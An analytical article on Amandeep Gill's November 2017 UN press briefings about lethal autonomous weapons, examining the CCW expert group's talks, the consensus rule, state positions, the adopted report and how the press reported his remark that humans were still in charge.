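# "The robots are not taking over the world": Amandeep Gill's November 2017 UN press briefing on autonomous weapons

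## The treaty, the expert group and its chair

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats met at the United Nations in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017 for the first formal talks about them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, told reporters that robots were not taking over the world and that humans were still in charge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a treaty against such weapons, replied that governments were moving too slowly. Whether either remark was fair depends partly on what such talks could produce.

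### What an autonomous weapon is

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a broad one. Neil Davison of the ICRC's arms unit set it out in a collection of papers that UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, published for the November talks. The definition covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that selects a target (searches for, detects, identifies and tracks it) and attacks it without human intervention. It excludes a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick the target and fire.

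Autonomous weapons are not new under that definition. Davison's examples of existing ones include missile and rocket defence systems. Once a crew switches on such a system, its sensors detect an incoming rocket, its software classifies the rocket as a threat and the system fires at it. The definition also covers some sentry guns, certain torpedoes and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The ICRC deliberately made the definition broad so that it could describe the whole field without deciding in advance which weapons are unlawful.

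Davison worries about a mobile weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for a long time, with nobody supervising it or in contact with it. The commander who launches it will not know exactly where or when it will strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on that commander, not on the machine. The commander has to distinguish civilians from fighters, judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, and call off the attack if circumstances change. It is hard to see how a commander could do this without knowing exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

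Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition, and under the ICRC's they do. According to Stop Killer Robots' *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017), the United States and others took a narrower view that year, holding that LAWS "do not exist" and that the term excludes defensive systems and remotely piloted drones. The Campaign uses "killer robots" only for weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human control, and what counts as meaningful human control is also disputed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wrote in the foreword to the UNODA collection that no technical barrier to deploying LAWS remained, though there were arguably "normative barriers" to using them against people or near civilians.

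### How the convention works

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describe it as an umbrella treaty. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, and states can add new ones. The original three dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, with mines and booby traps, and with incendiary weapons. Later protocols covered blinding lasers and unexploded munitions left after wars. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and not every party to the convention has accepted every protocol. By the end of 2017 the CCW had 125 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

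Campaigners often cite the protocol on blinding lasers. States agreed it in 1995, before any army had fielded such a weapon, and it prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. States seem to have complied. In the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties welcomed the absence of any confirmed use. The protocol is the best evidence that the CCW can ban a weapon before armies field it.

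The blinding-laser precedent may not fully apply to autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one specified effect, so states could describe it in a sentence. Autonomy is a property that many different weapons can have, and by the ICRC's definition armies already own some autonomous weapons. The Campaign also wants a broader ban than the laser protocol's, covering development and production as well as use.

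The parties to the CCW instructed the expert group to conduct its 2018 sessions and adopt its report by consensus (*Final report*, 2017). The 2017 session had also ended in consensus. Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines it as the absence of objection, so a government may dislike much of a text and still let it through. Russia did something like this in December 2016, when it openly opposed creating an expert group on LAWS but did not block it.

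A government that does object, however, can block a decision for everyone. When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used similar objections in 2024 to make the annual meeting informal, Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. By the middle of the 2026 conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The week still ended without a specific mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is difficult to know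 how many governments really opposed such a mandate. Ebo and Prizeman, writing about another Geneva forum, point out that consensus lets states "hide behind" whichever delegation objects aloud.

There is a serious argument for the consensus rule. Militarily significant states take part in the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there, and a ban might achieve little if the states building autonomous weapons ignored it. A frustrated majority can also negotiate a treaty elsewhere. When the CCW's first review conference failed to agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines, Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa, and the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus proved impossible. States also negotiated the ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine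 treaty.

### The road to November 2017

Non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 to seek a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and its members included the disarmament groups PAX, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada. In April 2013 a UN special rapporteur published a report on the legal and ethical problems of what it called lethal autonomous robots, and the Human Rights Council debated them in May. In November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. The meeting's mandate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces, was only "to discuss the questions" that the emerging technologies raised.

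Three informal meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each about a week long. A French representative chaired the first and German representatives the other two. The meetings were not binding, and the chairs submitted their reports "under their own responsibility", which in practice means that no government had agreed to the contents. But the third meeting, in April 2016, ended with a recommendation to set up something more formal.

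The parties took that step at their Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, when they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The group was "open-ended", meaning that any interested state could attend. The parties gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Gill as its chair. It was to start with the characteristics of LAWS, a working definition and how existing law applies. Accountability, ethics, proliferation and the risk of an arms race were further down the list. The mandate did not instruct the group to negotiate a protocol. *States agree to a formal process on autonomous weapons* (2016), by disarmament campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, describes the parties as having taken "the most minimal steps possible" on this and every other issue before them.

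The parties had planned two five-day sessions, the second in November, but the money ran out before the first could be held. It was to run from 24 to 28 April 2017 if the funds were there by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. On 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador presiding over the CCW that year, announced that there was no money for August either.

Brazil was the main debtor. It had last paid its CCW dues in 2010 and accounted for 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*. The Campaign later put Brazil's share of the CCW's own debt at 70 percent. Other states also owed money, and Davis and Verbruggen give a second cause, a new UN financial system that required all the money for a meeting before it took place. That probably explains why debts going back to 2010 prevented a session in 2017.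 Arms Control Association's *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (2017) reported that even the November session was conditional on sufficient funds when Rowland wrote to the parties in June. Brazil, which later called for a ban at the November talks, paid about two months before they opened, and the CCW's deficit fell to $56,000.

The cancelled session was due to begin on 21 August. Bhandari (2017) reported that Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had prepared an open letter to coincide with it and released the letter anyway at the opening of an AI conference. The signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) warned that autonomous weapons could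 become "the third revolution in warfare" and that "we do not have long to act". It regretted the cancellation and urged the parties to redouble their efforts in November.

In the letter, the founders implored the parties to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The demand for a ban on use was more specific and came in the accompanying press release. Journalists mostly reported the letter as a call for a ban, as in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons*, though the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) does mention the difference, despite its title. The letter is good evidence that many people who built the technology were alarmed and wanted quick action, but weaker evidence that all 116 wanted the Campaign's treaty.

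### What a chair can decide

The founders also commended Gill's appointment. Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. The Conference also works by consensus, and its last substantive negotiation produced the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

A chair's main power is setting the agenda, which shapes what states discuss without requiring them to decide anything of substance. Gill drew up the programme of work and a short "food-for-thought" paper of questions for delegations, and arranged the week around panels of invited experts on technology, military effects, and law and ethics. He also steered the group away from trying to define LAWS, because earlier discussions had stalled on it. The Campaign disliked several of these choices. It complained that human rights was no longer on the programme, that general questions about AI and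 society might take time away from the weapons, and that a working definition would have to wait until 2018.

The chair also drafts the group's report. Gill showed his draft to delegations on the Thursday and returned on the Friday with an amended version and a summary of the discussions in his own name. States adopted the report at about seven that evening, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). But the chair needs the consent of every delegation, so he can only draft what the most reluctant of them will accept. Gill could not put a text to a vote, widen the mandate or open negotiations on a treaty. The report went to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties the following week, where they would decide whether the talks continued. Gill did not fully control the schedule either. In December 2017 the CCW's officeholders told states that the next session would move forward to February,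 but in January, after checking on rooms and money, Gill announced that it would be in April after all. A chair's remarks to the press have no standing in this procedure and do not commit any government.

Gill had already written, in his introduction to the UNODA collection, that this technology was perhaps different because of "the prospect of losing human control" over the waging of war. He added that 18 months was a long time in technology and that the CCW needed to catch up. He planned for the group to first establish the facts about the technology and its military uses and agree on a common vocabulary, and to explore policy options only in the next stage. When the delegations met on 13 November, 19 months after the last informal meeting, they had five of their ten days left for the first stage.

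## What Gill told reporters on 10 and 17 November 2017

Gill spoke to reporters on 10 November 2017, the Friday before the talks, and again on 17 November, the day they ended. The UN's notices for the two appearances, UN Geneva's *Press Conference of the Group of Governmental Experts* and UN Geneva's *Press Briefing*, give only his name, his titles and the subject. The UN recorded the talks themselves, and UN Geneva's *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) lists the speakers in the last morning's session with times to the second. But there seems to be no public recording or transcript of what Gill told journalists. His words survive mainly in stories by Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Associated Press (AP), which quoted different parts.

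### The press conference of 10 November

The fullest account of the first press conference is AFP's *UN to host first talks on use of 'killer robots'* (Simon, 2017). It reported Gill's view that anyone hoping for a ban would be disappointed and that even a treaty was far off. "It would be very easy to just legislate a ban", Gill told reporters, but "rushing ahead in a very complex subject is not wise". He said the talks were "just at the starting line". He expected delegates to spend part of the week finding out which weapons were being developed, with technology companies and civil society taking part.

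Gill's claim that a ban would be easy is odd, because any one government could block it under the consensus rule, and he had just described it as far off. The two statements are consistent only if by "legislate" he meant writing the text. A sentence prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons is easy to draft but achieves little if states disagree about which weapons it covers. That is a reasonable point, but Gill's wording made the diplomats seem to be holding back from something they could achieve. Simon's quotation has an ellipsis just before "rushing ahead", so part of Gill's reasoning may be missing.

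Gill also saw common ground on the principle that people must "remain responsible for decisions that involve life and death", though opinions varied on how human control should work in practice. "Responsible" is a weak word here, because IHL makes a commander responsible for an attack whether or not the commander picked the target. A government could accept Gill's principle and still field a weapon that searches for hours with nobody watching it. The Campaign wanted a much stronger requirement, that a person take the final decision to kill.

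### The press conference of 17 November

Gill probably spoke on the afternoon of the last day, before states adopted the group's report at about seven. The chair had closed the morning session at 12:37, and AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017) describes the five days of discussions as still wrapping up. The other main account is Associated Press' *UN To Debate Future Use Of 'Killer Robots'*. Both agencies quote Gill as beginning the famous remark with "Ladies and gentlemen, I have news for you", but their reports otherwise have little in common.

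| Subject | AFP | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge" | The same, with "So that is good news" between the two halves |
| Tone | "we have to be careful in not emotionalising or dramatising this issue" | The same, in American spelling |
| The week's work | "I am very happy with the start we made" | – |
| Timing | "It would be unwise for us to rush into (anything) at this stage" | – |
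| Prospects | A ban, or even agreed rules, remained distant (paraphrase) | – |
| Options | – | A legally binding instrument, a code of conduct or a technology review process (paraphrase) |
| Next meeting | Probably two weeks in 2018 | A plan to meet again in 2018 |

AFP reported that Gill was content, thought haste unwise and considered a ban distant. AP reported him as saying that the ideas on the table included a treaty and a code of conduct, which would not be legally binding. AP does not explain what a technology review process would involve. Both accounts can be accurate, but Gill sounds more opposed to a treaty in AFP's, and the strongest evidence for that opposition is thin. The forecast that a ban was distant is AFP's paraphrase. In the warning against haste, the reporter supplied the bracketed word "anything", so Gill may have been warning against rushing into something more specific.

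Gill also sounded less content inside the meeting. On the Friday afternoon, most states complained that the draft report lacked ambition and urgency. According to Wareham, Gill replied that from a national perspective he shared the disappointment, that it could sharpen the focus of the next year's discussion, and that states could take up policy directions then. This is consistent with what he told reporters, since a chair can be pleased that the talks took place at all, after two cancelled dates, and still find the result meagre. But reporters heard only that he was pleased, so "very happy with the start" is poor evidence that he was complacent.

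### What Gill was replying to

The agencies differ on why Gill mentioned robots. According to AFP, he was trying to ease criticism of the conference's slow progress, and he gave the warning about emotion in response to the same criticism. The Associated Press reporter put the same words after a paragraph about science-fiction films in which robots decide for themselves to kill people, and wrote that Gill "played down such concerns".

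If AFP is right, the remark is an argument for patience. Gill answers a complaint that governments are too slow by saying that humans are still in charge, which implies that there is time. In AP's version, the remark is closer to a joke. The extra words "So that is good news" support this reading because they complete the joke that begins with "I have news for you". A joke about Hollywood robots doesn't commit Gill to any view on the timetable. It also rebuts a fear that has little to do with the case made by the Campaign, which was worried about armies choosing to hand over the decision to kill.

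AFP is probably right that Gill was answering a complaint about pace. It says so outright, whereas AP's paragraph on films is its own background and doesn't mention anyone asking about them. AP could still be right about the target of his remark, because "emotionalising or dramatising" is a strange reply to a complaint about pace unless Gill thought alarm was driving it. He had some grounds for thinking so. On the Monday of the talks, the Campaign had hosted a screening of *Slaughterbots*, a film of nearly eight minutes about small drones that hunt people down, and its representatives briefed the Geneva press corps on the day of Gill's remark. Neither agency reports that Gill mentioned the film, so the connection is a guess.

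It is also unclear whether Gill made the two remarks together. AP prints an ellipsis between "in charge" and "We have to be careful", and AFP's version of the second sentence begins with "I think". If the ellipsis replaces only those two words, Gill made both remarks together in response to the criticism of the pace. If it replaces more, he may have been answering different questions.

Most readers met the remark at second hand. Wareham lists at least 369 articles on the November meetings, many of them reprints. The Guardian and Newsmax ran AFP's story, while ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC ran AP's. Other outlets rearranged the pieces:

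- RT put only the robots half in its headline, and so did IBTimes UK's *'Killer robots' are here to stay for now* in its subheading. The IBTimes headline also implies that such weapons already existed, which UN officials were denying that week.
- HotHardware's *UN Autonomous Weapons Chief Declares Killer Skynet Robots Won't Rule Over Humans* added Skynet, the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. In the text the writer used the quotation to show Gill denying that an arms race was under way. Neither agency reported any such denial.
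- TheJournal.ie (2017) joined the remark with a "But" to the technology founders' open letter of August, as if Gill had been answering Elon Musk.
- Sulleyman (2017), in *'Killer robots' will start slaughtering people if they're not banned soon*, used both framings. The robots line appears there as a reply to a warning about weapons of mass destruction, and the line about emotion, several paragraphs later, as a reply to criticism of the pace.

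### What follows from humans being in charge

On 17 November, Gill said that humans were in charge, that the debate was too emotional, that haste was unwise, and that a ban was a long way off. The coverage tended not to distinguish these claims, though each could be true even if the others were false.

Humans were in charge in November 2017, at least in the sense that no weapon went into action unless someone decided to deploy it. It was less clear that they controlled each individual strike. UN officials told Associated Press that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet "in theory". Yet Nakamitsu, in her foreword to the UNODA collection, wrote that armed forces already used autonomous systems in limited environments such as the open seas, generally far from civilians. Humans were also in charge in a legal sense, since the group concluded that states remain responsible for the new weapons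 they deploy, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The claim that humans were in charge has held up fairly well if it means that machines were not choosing people to kill. In August 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts still knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly, although the ICRC's Laurent Gisel told reporters that autonomous weapons were in use on the battlefield.

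Both sides accepted Gill's point that humans were still in charge, and either could have used it, so it does not show that waiting was wise. The Campaign wanted a ban before armies fielded the weapons, and a pre-emptive ban makes sense only while humans are still in charge. States had banned blinding lasers before armies fielded them.

The urgency of negotiations depends on how long armies will take to field the weapons and how long states will take to agree on rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapons are ten years away and a treaty takes three years to negotiate. A two-year delay then does very little harm. If the weapons are five years away and the treaty takes four, the same delay means the treaty arrives a year too late. Humans are in charge on 17 November 2017 in both cases, so no one can tell from that fact which case they are in.

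On 10 November, Gill made a separate argument for patience, based on complexity. Governments that write a rule before they understand a technology may miss the dangerous weapons, cover harmless ones, or produce a rule that armies ignore. This argument is better than the robots line and doesn't depend on it. Its weakness is that it leaves open when negotiations should start. Neither agency reports Gill naming a date or saying how much governments would have to understand first, and after three years of informal meetings he described the talks as at the starting line.

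The complaint about tone was partly fair, since the phrase "killer robots" and the film were both meant to alarm. But some people asked for limits without dramatising. In Simon's story of 10 November, the ICRC's Neil Davison calmly repeated his worry about weapons that an army leaves active for hours, a problem that a quieter debate would still have had to address. Nakamitsu, who was not a campaigner, also called the prospects "disturbing" and urgent.

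Gill's forecast of delay has been right so far. Nearly nine years later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was still reporting demands that negotiations begin. But that does not justify the delay. A ban could have been distant because the subject was hard or because a few powerful governments did not want one, and only the first is a reason for patience. AP's story pointed to the second, reporting that Russia and Israel firmly opposed a formal ban and that the need for consensus made the least ambitious goals likely to prevail.

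### Gill's written introduction

Gill had written about the same subject at more length in his introduction to the UNODA collection. His language there was fairly dramatic, though he would soon warn reporters against drama. He raised the prospect of humans losing control over war to machines, and suggested that the weapon, until now separate from the person using it, "could in fact fuse with the wielder". He also implied that continued human control is only partly reassuring, since he described it as historically "imperfect and unwise".

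Strictly speaking, the introduction and the remark are consistent, because the introduction is about a prospect and the remark is about the present, and the "still" in "still in charge" leaves room for change. The policy is also the same in both, which is to establish facts and vocabulary first. Gill gave "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" as examples of terms that needed a common understanding. He was also more hopeful about the technology than the campaigners were, and wrote about its uses in medicine, education and farming.

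They fit less well on speed. In the introduction Gill described a field with "all the characteristics of non-linear change and unpredictability", in which policy makers might have to "scramble" to keep up. If the field does change like that, humans being in charge today is weak evidence of how long they will remain in charge. This seriously weakens the remark if Gill meant it to defend the pace, as AFP reported, but doesn't matter if he was only making fun of science fiction.

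The most charitable reading is that Gill wanted governments to learn quickly but legislate slowly, which is coherent and fits almost everything he said and wrote that month. But the schedule was slow even for learning. The group had met for five days in 2017 and expected to meet for about ten in 2018, though Gill himself had written in his introduction that 18 months was a long time in technology.

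## What the week of talks had agreed

Gill's remarks on 17 November partly summarized the week's talks, and most of that summary was accurate. Delegations had proposed a treaty and a code of conduct, as AP reported, but were far from agreeing on either. The "technology review process" was probably a proposal for either better national reviews of new weapons or a standing group of technical experts. But the experts Gill had invited were less reassuring than his remark that "humans are still in charge" suggests. Nearly every state that spoke wanted some human control over weapons, but in the report they adopted that evening, delegations promised only to study the subject.

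### Five days of panels and statements

Eighty-six countries took part. The week had ten half-day sessions, and Gill gave four of them to panels of invited experts. States spent two on general statements, one on Gill's paper of questions, one on what to do next and two on the report.

Ray Acheson's daily newsletter for Reaching Critical Will is the fullest account of who argued what. Reaching Critical Will's parent organisation co-founded the Campaign, and Acheson plainly sides with the states that wanted a ban. Wareham drew on Acheson's notes, and Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, drew on the newsletter, so agreement among the three adds little evidence. But Acheson usually names the states behind each position, including positions unwelcome to supporters of a ban.

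The technology panel met on the Monday afternoon. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) reports that Gill tried to keep it on AI in general, but delegations kept returning to weapons. Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex told them that there would be no ethical robots even in 50 years. Gary Marcus of New York University said that the AI systems of the time could not handle unusual situations or common sense, and that AI that doesn't understand the world may be scarier than AI that does. Russia then argued that LAWS were too far from deployment to worry about. The panellists disagreed. They said that weapons that could comply with IHL were a long way off, but that an army could already deploy a crude one that attacked a single category of person.

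Gill's line about robots probably came partly from this session. In his written summary of the panel, which Evans quotes, he described general AI as "not as close as many believe". Geneva Digital Watch's *Debate on lethal autonomous weapons unfolds* (2017) reported the group's view that the technology should be neither hyped nor underestimated. So Gill had good grounds for telling reporters that robots were not taking over the world. But the panellists worried mainly about stupid machines, which can kill the wrong people.

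The Tuesday morning session covered military effects. Patrick Bezombes, a French brigadier, divided weapons into remotely operated, supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. He said the group should look only at the fourth category because many countries already had the first three. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to leaving out existing technology. Christopher Korpela of the US military academy at West Point argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, because better information would let them strike more precisely. Egypt asked whether biased programming might increase casualties instead, and Sierra Leone asked what would happen when a machine malfunctioned. According to Acheson's *Losing control* (2017), Korpela did not answer Sierra Leone's question. Sierra Leone also pointed out that delegations had heard at earlier meetings that no commander would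 hand over such decisions to machines, but were now hearing about the advantages of doing so.

The legal and ethical panel followed that afternoon. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC argued that IHL requires a direct link between a human operator's decision and the outcome of an attack. Lawand also thought national weapon reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon is lawful, were necessary. But governments might interpret the law differently, so a weapon that failed one country's review could pass another's.

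### Breadth and definitions

Wareham had objected to this programme before it began. "There is a risk in going too broad at this moment", she told AFP, in a story Voice of America ran as *UN to Host Talks on Use of 'Killer Robots'*. During the week Human Rights Watch (2017) asked delegates when the CCW would move on from "talk shop or graduate seminar" to action, and complained that governments were questioning academics instead of deliberating with each other. On the Thursday a dozen states also urged the group to move from expert panels to policy. Uganda asked why states weren't listening to the panellists they had already heard.

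Davis and Verbruggen explain that Gill had kept the discussion broad to avoid another deadlock over definitions, and wanted delegations to understand the underlying issues better first. On the Wednesday afternoon, sixteen delegations responded to his discussion paper, and many of them immediately returned to definitions.

They disagreed most about whether a definition should cover weapons that armies already had. France, Germany and Russia wanted it to cover only future systems, which would have left existing arsenals alone. Brazil and Egypt did not want to exclude existing ones. The definitions on offer also differed enormously in scope:

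- Norway's covered any system that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force "without human intervention". A loitering munition could meet that description.
- The Dutch one, which Teicher (2017), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, reproduces, covered weapons that attack targets matching preset criteria after a person has deployed them in the knowledge that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.
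- The British one required a system to understand a high level of intent and work out for itself how to achieve it. Hardly anything in 2017 could have qualified.

Russia rejected the ICRC's approach, which defines autonomous weapons by who selects the target. It argued that machines were already better at targeting than people, and it did not want a definition that implied returning the task to people. This supports the view in DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* that states' definitions reflect their capabilities and strategic interests as well as their ethics. If so, further study of the technology would not have settled the disagreement.

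In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017), Acheson described a "catch-22" in which Britain thought it too early for a ban because states had not defined the weapons, and Israel thought it too early to define them. Teicher, who attended for the ICT4Peace Foundation, reports that some states had come to see the insistence on a definition as a sort of filibuster. Egypt pointed out that states had started work on the blinding-laser ban without a definition. Peru thought a rough definition was enough to begin with.

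Gill's decision to put definitions aside seems defensible to the extent that it denied reluctant governments an easy excuse for five days. Wareham was right that the panels used up a lot of time, four of the ten half-days. But a narrower agenda probably would not have produced a stronger result, because several governments did not want any result that year.

### Who wanted what

The main positions, as Wareham and Acheson (2017), in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, recorded them, were these:

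| Preferred outcome | Supporters |
|---|---|
| A ban | 22 states, including Brazil, Iraq and Uganda, which joined that week |
| A binding instrument that bans or restricts LAWS | The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries |
| A political declaration, perhaps followed by a code of conduct | France and Germany, with support from Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland |
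| No concrete outcome yet | China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States |

Not all of the 22 were parties to the CCW. The record of the CCW's annual meeting a week later lists Egypt as a signatory (it had signed the treaty but not ratified it) and Ghana and Zimbabwe as observers.

Two countries' positions are hard to classify. Latvia supported a declaration but warned against taking action before states knew what they were acting on. Acheson counted China among the supporters of a ban on Wednesday and among the opponents of any tangible outcome on Thursday. China dismissed voluntary measures as "interim placebos" and asked for "fundamental solutions", but it also wanted a definition first and thought a treaty without the major powers would be meaningless. These views are compatible, but in 2017 their practical effect was to oppose everything on offer.

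The Campaign claimed that most states now wanted new international law. The claim rests largely on the Non-Aligned Movement's statement, which Venezuela read out. Wareham reasoned that because the movement has more than 100 members, most states now saw a need to act swiftly. The statement is evidence for the Campaign's claim, since it asked for a binding instrument and members who disliked it could have objected. But it did not specifically call for a ban, and it is hard to know how strongly each member felt. India, a founder of the movement and Gill's own country, warned on the Monday against jumping to a consensus on regulations when states did not fully understand the technology, so it seems wrong to count India as wanting new law quickly.

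Fewer states asked for new law individually. Thirty-five countries spoke in Thursday's debate on the way ahead, and Acheson lists 13 of them as supporting a binding instrument. All but Sri Lanka were already on the list of 22. Zambia and Sierra Leone had spoken in favour the day before. Together, these states were well short of a majority of the 86 countries attending.

The evidence supports a weaker claim much better, that most states wanted some result. Adding the supporters of a declaration and the states that asked for concrete work brings the total to 23 of the 35 speakers, without counting Latvia. The opposition was small but included the United States and Russia, and under the consensus rule one objection was enough to block a decision. Teicher blames the defeat of the others' hopes on their view that it was too early even to negotiate a declaration. Gill was therefore right that a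 ban was distant, and states could not agree even on a non-binding declaration that year.

### Two drafts and a final text

Gill presented his first draft of the report on the Thursday, and delegations spent the afternoon on its wording. Most disputes were about the conclusions.

One was about the word "potential", which the draft attached to LAWS. Brazil and Egypt objected to it because some existing systems might need attention too. Gill replied that removing it would imply that armies had already deployed such weapons, a question he was trying to avoid. Russia wanted to keep the word, and the adopted text still refers to the "potential development and use" of LAWS. This wording formally leaves that question open, but it suits the governments that saw LAWS as a future problem.

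China wanted to delete the paragraph on IHL, arguing that there was no consensus on how it framed the law and that IHL might rule out autonomous weapons altogether. Every state agreed that IHL applied, but China was probably worried that a sentence applying it to LAWS would suggest that an army could use them lawfully. Switzerland answered that the paragraph did not legitimise any weapon, and that deleting it would raise doubts about whether IHL covered some weapons. Eight other states also defended the paragraph. China then offered a version in which the use of LAWS "should" comply with IHL, but New Zealand insisted on "must". China also suggested a sentence on whether existing law was sufficient, which the United States considered premature.

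Kazakhstan proposed that the draft say the group "concludes" these points rather than "affirms" them. Gill was wary, for legal reasons, of suggesting that the group had concluded anything. When Brazil complained that the phrase "human involvement" prejudged the debate about human control, Gill explained that he had chosen it to avoid all the terms that states were arguing over. His caution probably helped him get a text through, but it also meant that the text settled very little.

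Another dispute was over a line stating that civilian industry was driving the technology. Egypt objected that militaries were driving it too. Acheson's *These are the droids we're looking for* (2017) recounts that the line stayed in two drafts before its opponents got it removed, and describes it as an attempt to conceal the arms industry's role. There is no direct evidence of that motive, but Egypt was right that militaries were also driving the technology. Evans describes a Pentagon strategy of the time for keeping ahead of rival militaries, and autonomous weapons were among its priorities.

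Brazil also asked for the report to record that a clear majority supported a binding instrument. The adopted conclusions call only for more discussion of "possible options", without prejudging the outcome.

### What states adopted

The first press reports of Gill's remarks had already appeared when states adopted the report on the Friday evening. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* (2017) lists its main conclusions:

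- IHL applies fully to all weapons, including the potential development and use of LAWS.
- States remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict.
- The group's work should not hamper civilian research or access to civilian technology.
- The group should further assess how humans and machines interact in the development and use of these weapons.
- It should also discuss options for dealing with the humanitarian and security risks, and meet for ten days in 2018.

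The first two conclusions mostly restate existing law. As Evans notes, the International Court of Justice had already found in 1996 that IHL applies to all weapons, including future ones. The last two conclusions are plans for more discussion. The conclusion on responsibility is narrower than the principle Gill had described on 10 November, because it assigns responsibility to states and does not require a person to control an attack.

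Gill's own summary, annexed to the report, goes further. According to its account of the legal panel, IHL requires a minimum level of human control, including the ability to intervene after someone has activated the weapon. A weapon that fits the Dutch definition would not meet that requirement, because nobody can stop it once the attack begins. Mexico and Pakistan wanted the summary marked as Gill's alone, so it is weak evidence of what governments accepted.

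In the summary, Gill also called it regrettable that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion. This may help explain the disappointment he admitted to delegates on the Friday. India had warned against hasty regulation, so the lack of discussion may have disappointed him more than the lack of law.

The CCW's parties approved the plan at their annual meeting on 24 November. They "noted" Gill's report, "welcomed" its conclusions and kept him as chair. None of the states that discussed the report opposed continuing the talks. Human Rights Watch had asked for at least four weeks of meetings and a more ambitious objective than formulating options. Few governments asked for more than two weeks, mainly because of money, according to Wareham. A footnote to the decision makes the schedule depend on the CCW's finances, as China had suggested.

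The group's first task for 2018 was to discuss the characteristics of the weapons. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that the group spent its first two days on this when it met again on 9 April, about five months after Gill had postponed the argument over definitions.

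## The campaigners' case against waiting, and what followed

By the time the group discussed the characteristics of LAWS in April 2018, the Campaign had already called 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy. Wareham records the phrase as a criticism of the CCW's parties, who had only extended the old mandate at their annual meeting in late November, so it was not a reply to Gill's remark that humans were still in charge. The press stories of 17 November quote four other critics alongside Gill. Probably none of them was answering his remark, though a reader could easily think so.

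### Who was answering whom

Mary Wareham came closest to answering Gill. She told AFP that countries did not have time "to waste just talking about this subject", and that armies and defence companies were "sinking a lot of money" into the weapons. Her remarks contradict Gill's warning against haste, but AFP does not report that anyone put his words to her. She and other campaigners held their own briefing for the Geneva press that day, and she may have spoken before he did.

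Steven Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, told the Associated Press that governments were "not moving fast enough". He wanted a treaty by the end of 2019, which the AP reporter called a long shot. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC told AFP by email that limits were "urgently needed" because the technology was moving fast, and that states now had to decide what effective human control meant in practice. The ICRC had not called for a ban, so Gill's argument on 10 November against rushing into one did not address Lawand's call for urgent action.

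Toby Walsh spoke at a side event earlier in the week, so he cannot have been replying to Gill. He said that an arms race was already happening and that autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction. He was confident of a ban but worried that states might "wait for people to die first".

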